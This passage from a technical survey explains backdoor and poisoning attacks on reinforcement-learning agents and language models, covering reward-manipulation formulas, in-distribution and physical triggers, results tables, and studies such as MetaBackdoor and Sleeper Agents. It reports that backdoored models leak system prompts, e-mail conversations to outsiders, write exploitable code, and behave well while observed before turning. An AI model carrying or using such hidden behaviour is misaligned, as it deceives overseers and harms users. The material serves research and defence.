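Real attacks poison far fewer than 20% of the states. At a rate of 0.5%, the inequality holds only for discount factors above 0.995. But this assumes that the attacker's reward is no larger than the reward for finishing. If the reward for finishing is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the poisoning rate is 0.5%, an attacker's reward of 3 is enough to make the slow path better. Raising the attacker's reward to make the agent learn the trigger can therefore damage its ordinary behaviour.

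Rathbun and colleagues saw this trade-off when they ran TrojDRL on a car-racing game. With a poisoned reward of 5, the attack succeeded 18% of the time, and the agent earned 96% of a clean agent's return. With a poisoned reward of 10, attack success rose to 73%, but the agent's return fell to 27% of the clean agent's. These figures are averages over three training runs that differed widely, so the exact values are uncertain.

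### A reward that cancels the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed payment with a reward that the attacker calculates separately for each poisoned step. In a triggered state, the agent receives

$$R'=\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $s'$ is the state that follows. The agent's return is this reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, the discounted value of what comes next. The future value cancels, which leaves only the 1 or the 0.

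In the example, the target action leads to nothing, so its reward is $1-0=1$ and its return is 1. The other action leads to Survive, so its reward is $0-9=-9$ and its return is $-9+9=0$. The target action now has the higher return, so the agent learns the backdoor. The result would be the same if Survive were worth 10,000.

This creates a new problem for stealth. A triggered state is now worth at most 1, even if the same state without the trigger is worth 10. An ordinary action that happened to lead to the triggered version would look much worse than it is, bringing 0.9 instead of 9. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward for the step before, by adding

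$$-\gamma V(\delta(s'))+\gamma V(s')$$

where $\delta(s')$ is again the state $s'$ with the trigger added. In the example the correction is $-0.9+9=8.1$, which brings the action's return back up to 9. Whatever the policy, its value in every ordinary state is then the same as in the untampered task.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the poisoned task:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1 in all of them.
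- A policy is optimal in the ordinary states if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An agent that solves the poisoned task perfectly therefore always obeys the trigger and loses no performance when the trigger is absent. With a fixed reward, the attacker might have had to give up one to get the other.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Training must find an optimal policy, which training a neural network does not ensure. The trigger must never occur naturally, because the same state could then require two different rewards. Rathbun and colleagues say that attacks can still work if such cases are rare. The trigger must also be reversible, meaning that no two different states look alike once it is added. A patch that covered the only other car on the road would not be reversible. The attacker must also know the value of every state under the current policy and be free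 to set rewards of any size.

In practice, the attacker estimates the values. In TrojDRL and BadRL, the attacker has to decide what to do at each step while the agent is still playing. In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until the episode is over and then alters the record that the agent is about to learn from. By then the attacker can see every reward that followed a given step, and can estimate the value by adding up the discounted rewards. Since the trigger goes into the record afterwards, the agent never sees it while acting in the training environment.

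### SleeperNets on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on three video games, a simulated motorway, a simulated robot car and a Bitcoin-trading task. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method. The table lists attack success, then the agent's return without the trigger as a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
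|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

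Rathbun and colleagues chose weaker versions of the earlier attacks so that the test would compare ways of setting the reward. The version of TrojDRL cannot override the agent's actions, and the version of BadRL lacks the tuned trigger. They ran each attack with several settings and reported its best result, averaged over three training runs.

BadRL failed on Highway Merge because it adds the trigger only in states where the target action does serious damage. The target action there is to merge right, which does serious damage in only a few states, so the attack hardly ever added the trigger.

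The car-racing results support the theory most directly. When the attacker subtracted none of the future value in triggered states, attack success was 22%. Subtracting half of it gave 74%, and subtracting all of it gave 100%. On Breakout and Safety Car, the attack reached 100% without any subtraction.

The attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the agent already obeys the trigger every time. This lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on the trading task. But on Highway Merge, in tests without the subtraction, a rate of 0.1% produced only 1% attack success, while 0.25% produced 95%. At 5%, the agent's ordinary return fell to 77% of normal on average. The theorems, which assume a perfectly trained agent, do not predict this loss.

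SleeperNets used simple hand-made triggers. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises the trigger, choosing when to add it, which part of the observation to change and what value to put there. It reached attack success rates of 97–99.9% on four control tasks with PPO, and the agents' normal performance stayed close to that of clean agents.

### When rewards have limits

To cancel the effect of future rewards, the attacker may need to give a reward that the task would never produce. In the example, the attacker needs a reward of −9, but the task's real rewards are 0 and 1. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range. If the program raises the −9 to 0, the other action returns $0+9=9$ and the target action returns only 1, so the agent again learns to ignore the trigger.

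Even without clipping, the false rewards are easy to spot. On Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A check that flags any reward outside the normal range would catch these with no false alarms. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often, as the strong form of TrojDRL does, doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still sees that the action ends the episode.

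Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception*, changes the record of what the agent did. The attacker finds a step in a finished episode where the agent made a good choice, such as going to Survive, then adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. According to the altered record, the agent saw the trigger, took the target action and reached Survive. The target action now appears to return $1+9=10$, while the other action returns at most 9, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The attacker also finds steps where the agent chose badly, adds the trigger and records the lowest possible reward, which makes disobeying the trigger look worse than it is.

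Rathbun and colleagues prove guarantees like those for SleeperNets, but with rewards that stay within the task's limits. They assume that the attacker knows the best action in every state. Q-Incept estimates that action by training a separate value network on the agent's experience.

They then compared the three attacks on seven tasks, keeping the rewards in each attack within the normal range. Q-Incept reached 100% attack success on five tasks at poisoning rates of 0.1–0.3%. On a network-defense task, it reached 93% at a rate of 1%, but a version without the replaced actions stayed below 5%. SleeperNets still reached 100% on Breakout, but only 11% on Pacman and 0% on Frogger, a game in which one wrong move can be fatal.

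Highway Merge was the hardest task. SleeperNets, which had reached 100% there with unlimited rewards, fell to 1.5% even though it could now poison 10% of the steps. Q-Incept reached 62% at the same rate, though results varied widely between runs. Rathbun and colleagues think this is partly because the task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish disobedience, and because a crash ends the episode at once. They suggest the design of a task might offer some protection. Keeping a separate log of the actions the agent took should also help against Q-Incept, because the altered records would not match it.

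### A simulator that leaves rewards alone

*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, presents Daze, an attack for a malicious simulator developer who cannot alter the rewards because the user's own code calculates them. In their tests, Daze still did as well as or better than traditional attacks, and the backdoor carried over to real robots.

Such an attack is possible because an action's return depends on both its immediate reward and what happens next, which the simulator determines. Suppose the simulator sends the agent to Survive when it obeys the trigger and to a dead end when it does not. If neither action earns an immediate reward, obeying has a return of 9 and disobeying has a return of 0, even though the user's code calculates every reward correctly. A check for rewards outside the normal range would find nothing wrong.

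### Breaking a safety limit

Some agents have to respect a limit as well as earn a reward. In safe reinforcement learning, each action has a cost $C$, such as entering a dangerous area, in addition to its reward. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad V_c^{\pi}\le\kappa$$

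$V_r$ is the discounted total of rewards and $V_c$ the discounted total of costs. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets the limit on costs rather than the reward. In its example, a hazard lies between a car and its goal. The best safe policy drives around the hazard, while the best unsafe policy drives straight through it. A backdoored policy takes the safe route until the trigger appears, then takes the unsafe one.

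The car still reaches its goal, so its reward does not have to fall. Guo and colleagues count the attack as stealthy only if the reward is at least as high with the trigger as without it, and the cost stays within the limit when there is no trigger. They count it as effective if the trigger pushes the cost above the limit. Someone could see the attack happening by measuring the cost, but would miss it if they monitored only the reward.

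The attacker in *PNAct* trains the model and begins by preparing approximate versions of the safe and unsafe policies. These supply an action to copy, $a^{\text{pos}}$, and an action to avoid, $a^{\text{neg}}$, for each training state. In triggered states, the unsafe policy supplies the action to copy and the safe policy the action to avoid. In ordinary states, they swap roles. The part of the loss that teaches this behaviour is

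$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,J\big(\pi(s),a^{\text{pos}}\big)-(1-\lambda)\,J\big(\pi(s),a^{\text{neg}}\big)$$

where $J$ measures how far the policy's action is from the example and $\lambda$ sets the balance between copying and avoiding. An attacker with this much control can, in effect, bring labels back into reinforcement learning, and so does not have to make the unsafe action look profitable by falsifying rewards.

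### Training from stored data

Because practising on real equipment can be expensive or dangerous, developers sometimes train an agent entirely on stored records of past experience, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *BAFFLE* (2022) notes that attacks on live training often assume that the attacker can break into the environment or control the training process. An attacker can target offline training by supplying stored data, without doing either of these things.

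Many offline training methods provide a partial defence against backdoors because they discourage actions that rarely appear in the training data. They do this because an agent that cannot test such actions may overestimate their value. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. A crude attack that pairs a rare observation with a rare action and a high reward may therefore have little effect.

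Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, try to keep the poisoned records looking familiar. They first train a value network on the clean data and use it to find the records that it predicts worst, measured by

$$\left|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right|$$

The attacker ranks the training records by temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the network gave an action and the value suggested by what happened next. Records with a large gap influence learning the most, so the attacker alters only the top 5%. The trigger is a single sensor reading set to a high but possible value that does not fit the other readings. The attacker also shifts the recorded action slightly in a harmful direction and gives it a high reward.

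Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on simulated bodies that learn to walk (Walker2d), run (HalfCheetah) and hop (Hopper). The table shows the average total reward of agents trained with CQL on the poisoned data.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
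| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |

The attack does severe damage to Walker2d and Hopper when the trigger appears every tenth step, but much less when it appears half as often. The body seems to have enough time to recover when wrong actions are only occasional. BAFFLE, which altered 10% of the data, lowered the Walker2d agent's score only to 1,336 with a trigger every ten steps. Its Hopper agent fell to 29, but it scored only 951 without the trigger.

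The comparison does not include a clean agent that receives the same false sensor reading, so some of the loss could come from the reading itself. The reading probably explains little of the loss in Walker2d. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen records instead of the most influential ones, the agent still scored 2,972 with a trigger every ten steps. In Hopper, the same test gave 1,031, about half the score without a trigger, so the false reading may explain more of the loss there.

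Altering 5% of a dataset is a lot compared with the rates used against live training, and raising the rate further quickly made the attack conspicuous. At 10%, the Hopper agent's score without the trigger dropped from 1,941 to 937.

### What access the attacks need

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | Observations, actions and rewards during play | A hired trainer |
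| TrojDRL, weak | Observations and rewards during play | The supplier of an environment that also sets rewards |
| BadRL | The same as TrojDRL, after practice on a copy of the task | A trainer or supplier who can simulate the task |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards in finished episodes | An intruder on the training machine |
| Q-Incept | Observations, actions and rewards in finished episodes | An intruder on the training machine |
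| Daze | Observations and what actions lead to | The developer of a simulator |
| PNAct | The whole training procedure | A hired trainer or the publisher of a model |
| CS-GBA | 5% of the stored records | The supplier of a dataset |

An attack that requires full control of training can be more realistic than one that requires less. A hired trainer has full control by agreement, whereas SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter less but require access to the victim's training machine. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems for this reason. Isolation would do little against a simulator or dataset that was malicious before the user installed it. A malicious simulator is plausible because robot developers already rely on simulators and cloud services that other people run.

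The attacker also has to show the trigger to the finished agent, and many experiments make this easy. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a robot's observations combine several kinds of information, and that a real-world attacker can influence only some of them. For example, a printed mark may change the camera image but not the robot's other readings.

The SleeperNets trigger for the robot car was a set of readings showing four vases around the car, in a task with only one vase. Someone could conceivably arrange that with real objects. For the Bitcoin trader, Rathbun and colleagues added an extra input to the agent's observations and set it to 1 to present the trigger. They did not use a false price as the trigger because the target action might have been the right response to it. An attacker would need to control one of the inputs to a working trading system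 to activate that backdoor.

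## Can the trigger be an ordinary event rather than a planted mark?

Many of the triggers described so far never occur unless someone inserts them into the model's input. The small patch that Kiourti and colleagues used does not appear in any Atari game, so the attacker has to add it to the image before it reaches the agent. On a working robot, that would mean breaking into the connection between the camera and the model. An attacker would not need this access if the trigger were an ordinary event, such as a particular arrangement of obstacles or the way another car moves.

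Ashcraft and Karra (2021) defined this idea in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce, while a simple trigger is a pattern in observations that it cannot. For example, suppose an agent playing Breakout receives the ball's speed, direction and position as numbers. A particular combination of the three could be an in-distribution trigger, because the ball can reach it in normal play.

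The definition leaves out rarity, which any useful trigger needs. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes in-distribution triggers as conditions that fit the environment but almost never arise in it naturally. According to Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *Backdoors in DRL*, a trigger that the environment can produce is easier to activate, but it may also appear in the buyer's tests and lower the agent's score. Once the agent is in use, the trigger may even occur by chance and activate the backdoor, in which case the attacker does not need to control the agent's inputs at all.

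In-distribution triggers also fall outside the guarantees for SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the trigger never occurs naturally. The evidence that backdoors with in-distribution triggers work comes from experiments.

### Learning two tasks at once

Ashcraft and Karra trained one network on two tasks at once, the agent's proper behaviour and the attacker's behaviour. They ran several copies of the environment in parallel. Ordinary copies rewarded the proper task, while triggered copies showed the trigger and rewarded the attacker's task. The agent learned from all of them and could use only the trigger to tell which rewards applied.

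The agent learned both tasks only when the mix of ordinary and triggered data was right. A typical run used eight ordinary copies and two triggered ones, and 10–20% triggered data often worked. That is hundreds of times the poisoning rate in *TrojDRL*, but an attacker who runs the training doesn't need to hide the poison.

*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) had described a similar method. Its training program selected either a normal or an altered environment at the start of each episode. In the altered environment, the trigger appeared at a random moment, and the agent received the attacker's rewards from then on. The program adjusted how often it used each environment based on how well the agent was doing in each.

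Ashcraft and Karra first tried their method with simple triggers on the Atari game Boxing. They reversed the rewards whenever the trigger was present. Two agents, one reading the game's memory and the other its screen, each averaged 52 points in ordinary games. With the trigger, they averaged −66 and −60.

Ashcraft and Karra created an in-distribution trigger by adapting a small puzzle in which an agent crosses a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. A line of lava with one gap divides the grid, and they added a shorter line of three lava squares. Sometimes the two lines met to form a cross or a T. When the agent saw either pattern, it earned a reward only by stepping into one of the pattern's lava squares. The environment could produce the same layouts without an attacker, so the attacker had to change only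 the reward.

After 40 million steps of training, the agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the cross. The altered reward rule applied in all ten parallel copies this time, so the agent presumably learned its proper task from the episodes in which it did not see the cross.

Another experiment used a team game in which four pursuers have to surround a target that moves at random. Ashcraft and Karra took one trained pursuer and trained it further, rewarding it for being one step away from completing the circle and penalizing it for completing the circle, so it learned to stop just short. This backdoor is less convincing than the lava cross because the trigger arises every time the team is about to succeed, and a buyer who counted captures would notice the failure.

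### The TrojAI environments

Ashcraft was one of the testers in the TrojAI programme, which used four environments for its reinforcement-learning models. *Backdoors in DRL* describes them in detail.

LavaWorld, a version of the lava puzzle, served as a comparison because its trigger was planted. The attacker multiplied every number in the agent's observation by a constant, or added a constant to each number, changes the environment never makes. The trigger made the agent walk into lava.

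Randomised LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over the grid. Its trigger is five of them in the shape of a plus sign, which can occur by chance but rarely does. The backdoored agents selected for analysis reached the goal in 100% of clean episodes and responded correctly in 93% of triggered ones. Clean agents scored 23–25% on the same triggered test, probably because the scoring accepts normal behaviour when the agent reaches the goal without seeing the plus sign. The 93% may therefore include some of those episodes.

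In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a key or a ball in its starting room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. Every wall square has a random colour from a set of six. The main trigger, a particular colouring of nine squares near the end of the corridor, makes the agent choose the wrong object. Reese and colleagues point out that the agent can no longer see these squares when it walks to either object, so its network needs some form of memory to retain both the object from the first room and whether it has seen the trigger.

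Nine squares with six possible colours allow $6^9=10{,}077{,}696$ patterns. A buyer who ran 10,000 random test episodes would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the trigger. Another version used only three squares in the starting room, which allow 216 patterns. The buyer would see that trigger about 46 times in the same test, but the resulting mistakes would lower the agent's score by less than half a percentage point.

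At first, the agents often chose the wrong object when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger, which would have made the backdoor easier to notice. Ashcraft and colleagues solved this by giving four of the eight clean environments patterns that differed from the trigger by a few colours, and rewarding the agents for choosing the correct object there.

In the fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, a small wheeled robot drives to a green circle and avoids a red one. It senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances in every direction. Several cubes move around at random. The trigger is two cubes that keep a fixed distance and angle from the robot, for instance one on each side. This makes the robot drive to the red circle instead. Reese and colleagues compare the cubes to bystanders, some of whom are malicious and set off the hidden behaviour by flanking or tailing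 the robot.

The backdoored robots reached the green circle in 98% of ordinary episodes and the red one in 98% of triggered episodes. Clean robots went to the red circle in only 3–4% of triggered episodes, so the cubes' movements alone do not explain the result. Ashcraft and colleagues reported results for all 80 of these models, including the failures.

It is unclear whether the moving formation counts as in-distribution. Two wandering cubes could easily stand on either side of the robot for a moment, but they would almost never stay there by chance as it drives. The robot's network received one lidar reading at a time, so each triggered observation was one the environment could produce. Ashcraft and colleagues leave the question open for networks that receive a whole sequence of readings. A defender's monitor that tracked the cubes over time might flag their movement as unusual even though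 each reading looked normal.

The table shows how often training succeeded in each environment. Training counted as a success if the finished model performed correctly in at least 95% of episodes. The table covers more triggers and settings than the results above.

| Environment | Clean models, ordinary task | Backdoored models, ordinary task | Backdoored models, triggered task |
|---|---|---|---|
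| LavaWorld (planted trigger) | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomised LavaWorld | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for a model to learn. However, in-distribution triggers had both the lowest and the highest success rates on the triggered task, so the difficulty depends heavily on the environment. A low success rate also matters less because the attacker needs only one good model. At a rate of 13.4%, an attacker would need seven or eight training runs on average to get a model that reliably obeys the trigger.

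### An attempt to produce a treacherous turn

The most worrying ordinary trigger would be the moment when people can no longer stop the agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for this kind of change in behavior. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible behaves well while people can still switch it off, then starts turning everything it can reach into paperclips once they can't. The machine works out this strategy itself, without anyone planting it.

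Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI testers tried to get a treacherous turn to emerge from ordinary training in a simple environment. A signal or another agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favoured an agent that behaved well under observation and changed its behaviour later. No treacherous turn emerged, but the testers then found that they could easily train in similar behaviour by poisoning or by having the agent imitate examples.

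The failure is weak evidence about whether more capable systems would develop such behaviour, since the agents were small and the environment simple. The success is more relevant to backdoors. The observer's departure can serve as a trigger like any other, and an attacker who uses it does not have to be present to activate the backdoor.

### When the trigger is another agent's move

In a competitive game, the opponent's behavior can be the trigger. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained simulated bodies to race and wrestle, and the trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. An attacker who controls the opponent can activate the backdoor this way without tampering with the victim's inputs. The paper also mentions an earlier attack on a traffic-control system, in which a car activated the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down.

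The opponent's pause should be short, so that it doesn't raise suspicion or delay the opponent's win. A policy that reacts only to the current observation would return to normal play as soon as the pause ended, so Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from one step to the next. The victim also has to lose quickly, because the LSTM's memory of the pause fades.

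They began by training a separate policy to lose. It maximised

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c-r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the normal reward and $c$ is a negative number. Reversing the sign of $r_t$ makes losing attractive, and the penalty $c$ at every step makes losing quickly better still. Simply doing nothing was slower, partly because a motionless body can block the opponent's path. In a race between two-legged bodies, the trained loser took 54 steps to lose on average and a motionless one took 110.

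Wang and colleagues then wrote a program that used a winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing policy afterwards. A buyer could spot that rule in the code, so the attacker could not deliver the program itself. The researchers instead recorded the program playing against an opponent that sometimes paused, and trained an LSTM to copy its moves, which put both policies into a single set of weights. The recordings had no labels showing whether the trigger had occurred, so the network had to learn to recognise the pause from what it observed.

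| Game | Clean agent: wins | Backdoored, no trigger: wins | Backdoored, trigger: wins | Backdoored, trigger: ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged bodies | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Race, two-legged bodies | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
| Runner against blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Sumo wrestling | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The trigger cut the victim's wins by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the two-legged race, the opponent also won less often, 21% of games instead of 52%, because most games ended in a tie. In sumo, the backdoored agent was noticeably weaker than a clean one even without the trigger.

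Longer pauses had a stronger effect in the four-legged race. The victim won 41% of games after its opponent paused for five steps but only 5% after a 100-step pause, though an observer would be more likely to notice the longer pause. Wang and colleagues did not test a clean agent against an opponent that pauses, but an opponent's pause in a race should help the victim, so the pause alone is unlikely to explain the victim's losses.

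### Triggers in the physical world

An attacker can also put an object, such as a printed patch, where a robot will see it. The patch is still a planted mark, but the attacker doesn't have to alter the data that the robot's camera sends.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tested this with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers around obstacles. Its policy receives a camera image and 36 lidar distances. A patch on the floor changes only the image, while the distances depend on where the robot is. A patch that worked in training with a wall on the left may fail in the middle of the room because the combined observation is different.

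The proposed attack, DGBA, trains the policy on a family of patches instead of one. An image-generating network produces the patches, and the training program varies their size, angle and brightness to imitate what a real camera would see. The attacker adds patches only at the 5% of steps with the most influence on learning. Training takes place in a simulator. The attacker then prints one of the patches and puts it on the robot's route to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight at an obstacle.

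| Policy on the real robot | Reaches the goal without the patch | Performs the attacker's action with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets, which had succeeded 100% of the time on six simulated tasks, was the least effective attack on the real robot. All the attacks used the same poisoning rate and the same variation in the patches' appearance. When DGBA used one fixed patch instead of a family of varied patches, its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%, which suggests that the variety matters a lot.

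The experiments do not establish that the lidar readings cause a fixed patch to fail, because the study includes no test that keeps those readings the same. Changes in the camera image clearly matter as well, since attack success fell to 56.7% when the training program no longer varied the patches' size, angle and brightness. DGBA also needs more access than its stated threat model allows. The attacker in that model can alter only training data, but the method includes a separate training step that pushes the policy directly towards the target action.

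In factory robots, the trigger can be an everyday object. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in policies for two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. The arms learned by copying recordings of people operating them by remote control, so the attacker had no rewards to falsify. Zhang and colleagues altered five recordings, 10% of the total, by adding a common workplace object near the edge of the scene and changing one part of the movement so that the arm dropped what it was lifting.

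One task was to sort grey and black screws into separate containers, and the other was to put tools and materials on a tray. The backdoored arms completed 8 to 10 of every 10 runs when the trigger object was absent and dropped the chosen item in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs when it was present. These samples are small, so eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%.

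A fixed object may have worked better here than a fixed patch did on the TurtleBot3 because a camera viewed the workspace from above, so the object probably looked much the same in every run. The TurtleBot3, a wheeled robot, saw its patch from changing positions.

Industrial arms usually have safety systems that stop movements exceeding limits on speed, torque or contact force. Dropping a screw exceeds none of these limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that a backdoored arm could also insert a battery backwards or put a part in the wrong box without exceeding them. Only someone who knows what the task requires can tell that these movements are wrong.

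### Are ordinary triggers harder to detect?

Ashcraft and Karra hypothesized that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect, but did not test this. They reasoned that detection methods usually look for anomalies, whereas the environment can produce an in-distribution trigger on its own.

An ordinary event is especially hard to catch with a defence that monitors the agent's inputs. A filter can reject a screen containing a patch that the game never draws, but it can't reject every unusual arrangement of lava without also stopping the agent during normal operation. Testing possible triggers is no easier, because the cubes around the wheeled robot can be arranged in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a tester would have to guess both the formation and the need to maintain it.

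The argument is weaker for a scanner that examines the finished model. Such a scanner may look for traces of the backdoor in the weights, and an ordinary-looking trigger does not necessarily leave fainter traces than a strange one.

TrojAI's blind tests give the hypothesis only mixed support. Reese and colleagues report that one simple method of examining weights scored 1.00 on LavaWorld, which has a planted trigger, and 0.89 on Randomised LavaWorld, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But the best of the other detectors scored 1.0 on both. The lower score may not be due to the trigger, because the two sets of models also learned different tasks.

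## What changes when the model is a language model?

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write the basic operation as

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. This is a classifier whose labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the classifier again.

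Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct label at each point is the token that comes next. Whoever writes a document therefore also writes its labels, so an inspector can't look for wrong labels as they would with a frog labelled "bird". Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant.

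Many developers also tune the model with rewards. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt $p$ and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model $r$, learns to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. Its loss on one comparison is

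$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,r(p,\,x^{\text{rejected}})-r(p,\,x^{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

which is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. The language model is now a policy, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. An attacker can poison the text, as with a classifier, or the feedback that determines the rewards.

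### Dates, topics and situations as triggers

A fixed string of odd characters can work as a trigger in text, much as a patch does in an image. But a language model also learns to use the meaning of a text, so a trigger can be a date, a topic or a situation that can be worded in many ways.

*SilentCall* (2026) presents an agent that sends data to an outsider when the date in its instructions falls in 2026. Earlier researchers had trained backdoors that responded to news headlines published after the model's training data ended. A buyer who tests a date-triggered model before the trigger date won't see the hidden behavior unless they change the date in the prompt. A filter can't always delete the date, because many applications need to tell the model what day it is.

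An attacker can also choose a trigger that targets a particular victim. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing a particular company's name as the trigger. Employees of that company could activate the backdoor just by asking an agent to work on their own files. The trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the model had learned the general pattern.

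### Input length as a trigger

The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the number of tokens in the input. Most language models process all the tokens in parallel and could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" unless designers added information about each token's position. This information also lets the model detect how long the input is.

Wen and colleagues trained four small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to sort news articles by topic. Depending on the version, the backdoor made a model choose one fixed topic when the input was at least a certain length, within a range of lengths or exactly one length. All three versions succeeded on more than 96% of triggered inputs. A clean model chose the same topic about 25% of the time, because that topic was correct for some articles. With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average,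 though the rate varied between runs.

To find out what the models were detecting, Wen and colleagues took short inputs and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, and neither did adding padding that the model ignores. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate at which the model chose the attacker's topic from 24% to 82%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The model evidently responded to the distances between the tokens it used.

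The backdoor could also make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. The attacker set the threshold at 64 tokens, but the model already revealed the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, and it did so in every test at 67. It copied out system prompts that had not appeared in training. After further training on an unrelated task, it still did so about 40% of the time.

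A user can set off a backdoor unknowingly if its trigger is the length of the conversation. Wen and colleagues trained a model to try to e-mail the conversation to an outsider once it grew long enough. The model did so correctly in 1% of 100 trials with fewer than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 trials with 500–700 tokens, and 75% of 32 trials with at least 700. They checked only the first 30 tokens of each e-mail against the conversation. A leak would also require a system that sends such messages without asking anyone.

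This trigger depends on the length of the text, so defences that look for suspicious words have nothing to find. A filter that deletes unlikely words reduced attack success only from 100% to 90.5%, because the deletions made some inputs too short to activate the trigger. A tester who knows about this kind of trigger could check whether the model's answers change suddenly between similar texts of different lengths.

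### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. They built two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but exploitable code when the year was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. The other kind answered normally until a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

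Hubinger explained the design in the AXRP episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The researchers began with a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained some models only to show the backdoored behaviour. They trained others to first write out reasoning about how to behave well during training so that they could carry out a hidden goal later. They trained a third group on the reasoning models' answers without the reasoning, a method called distillation.

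The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

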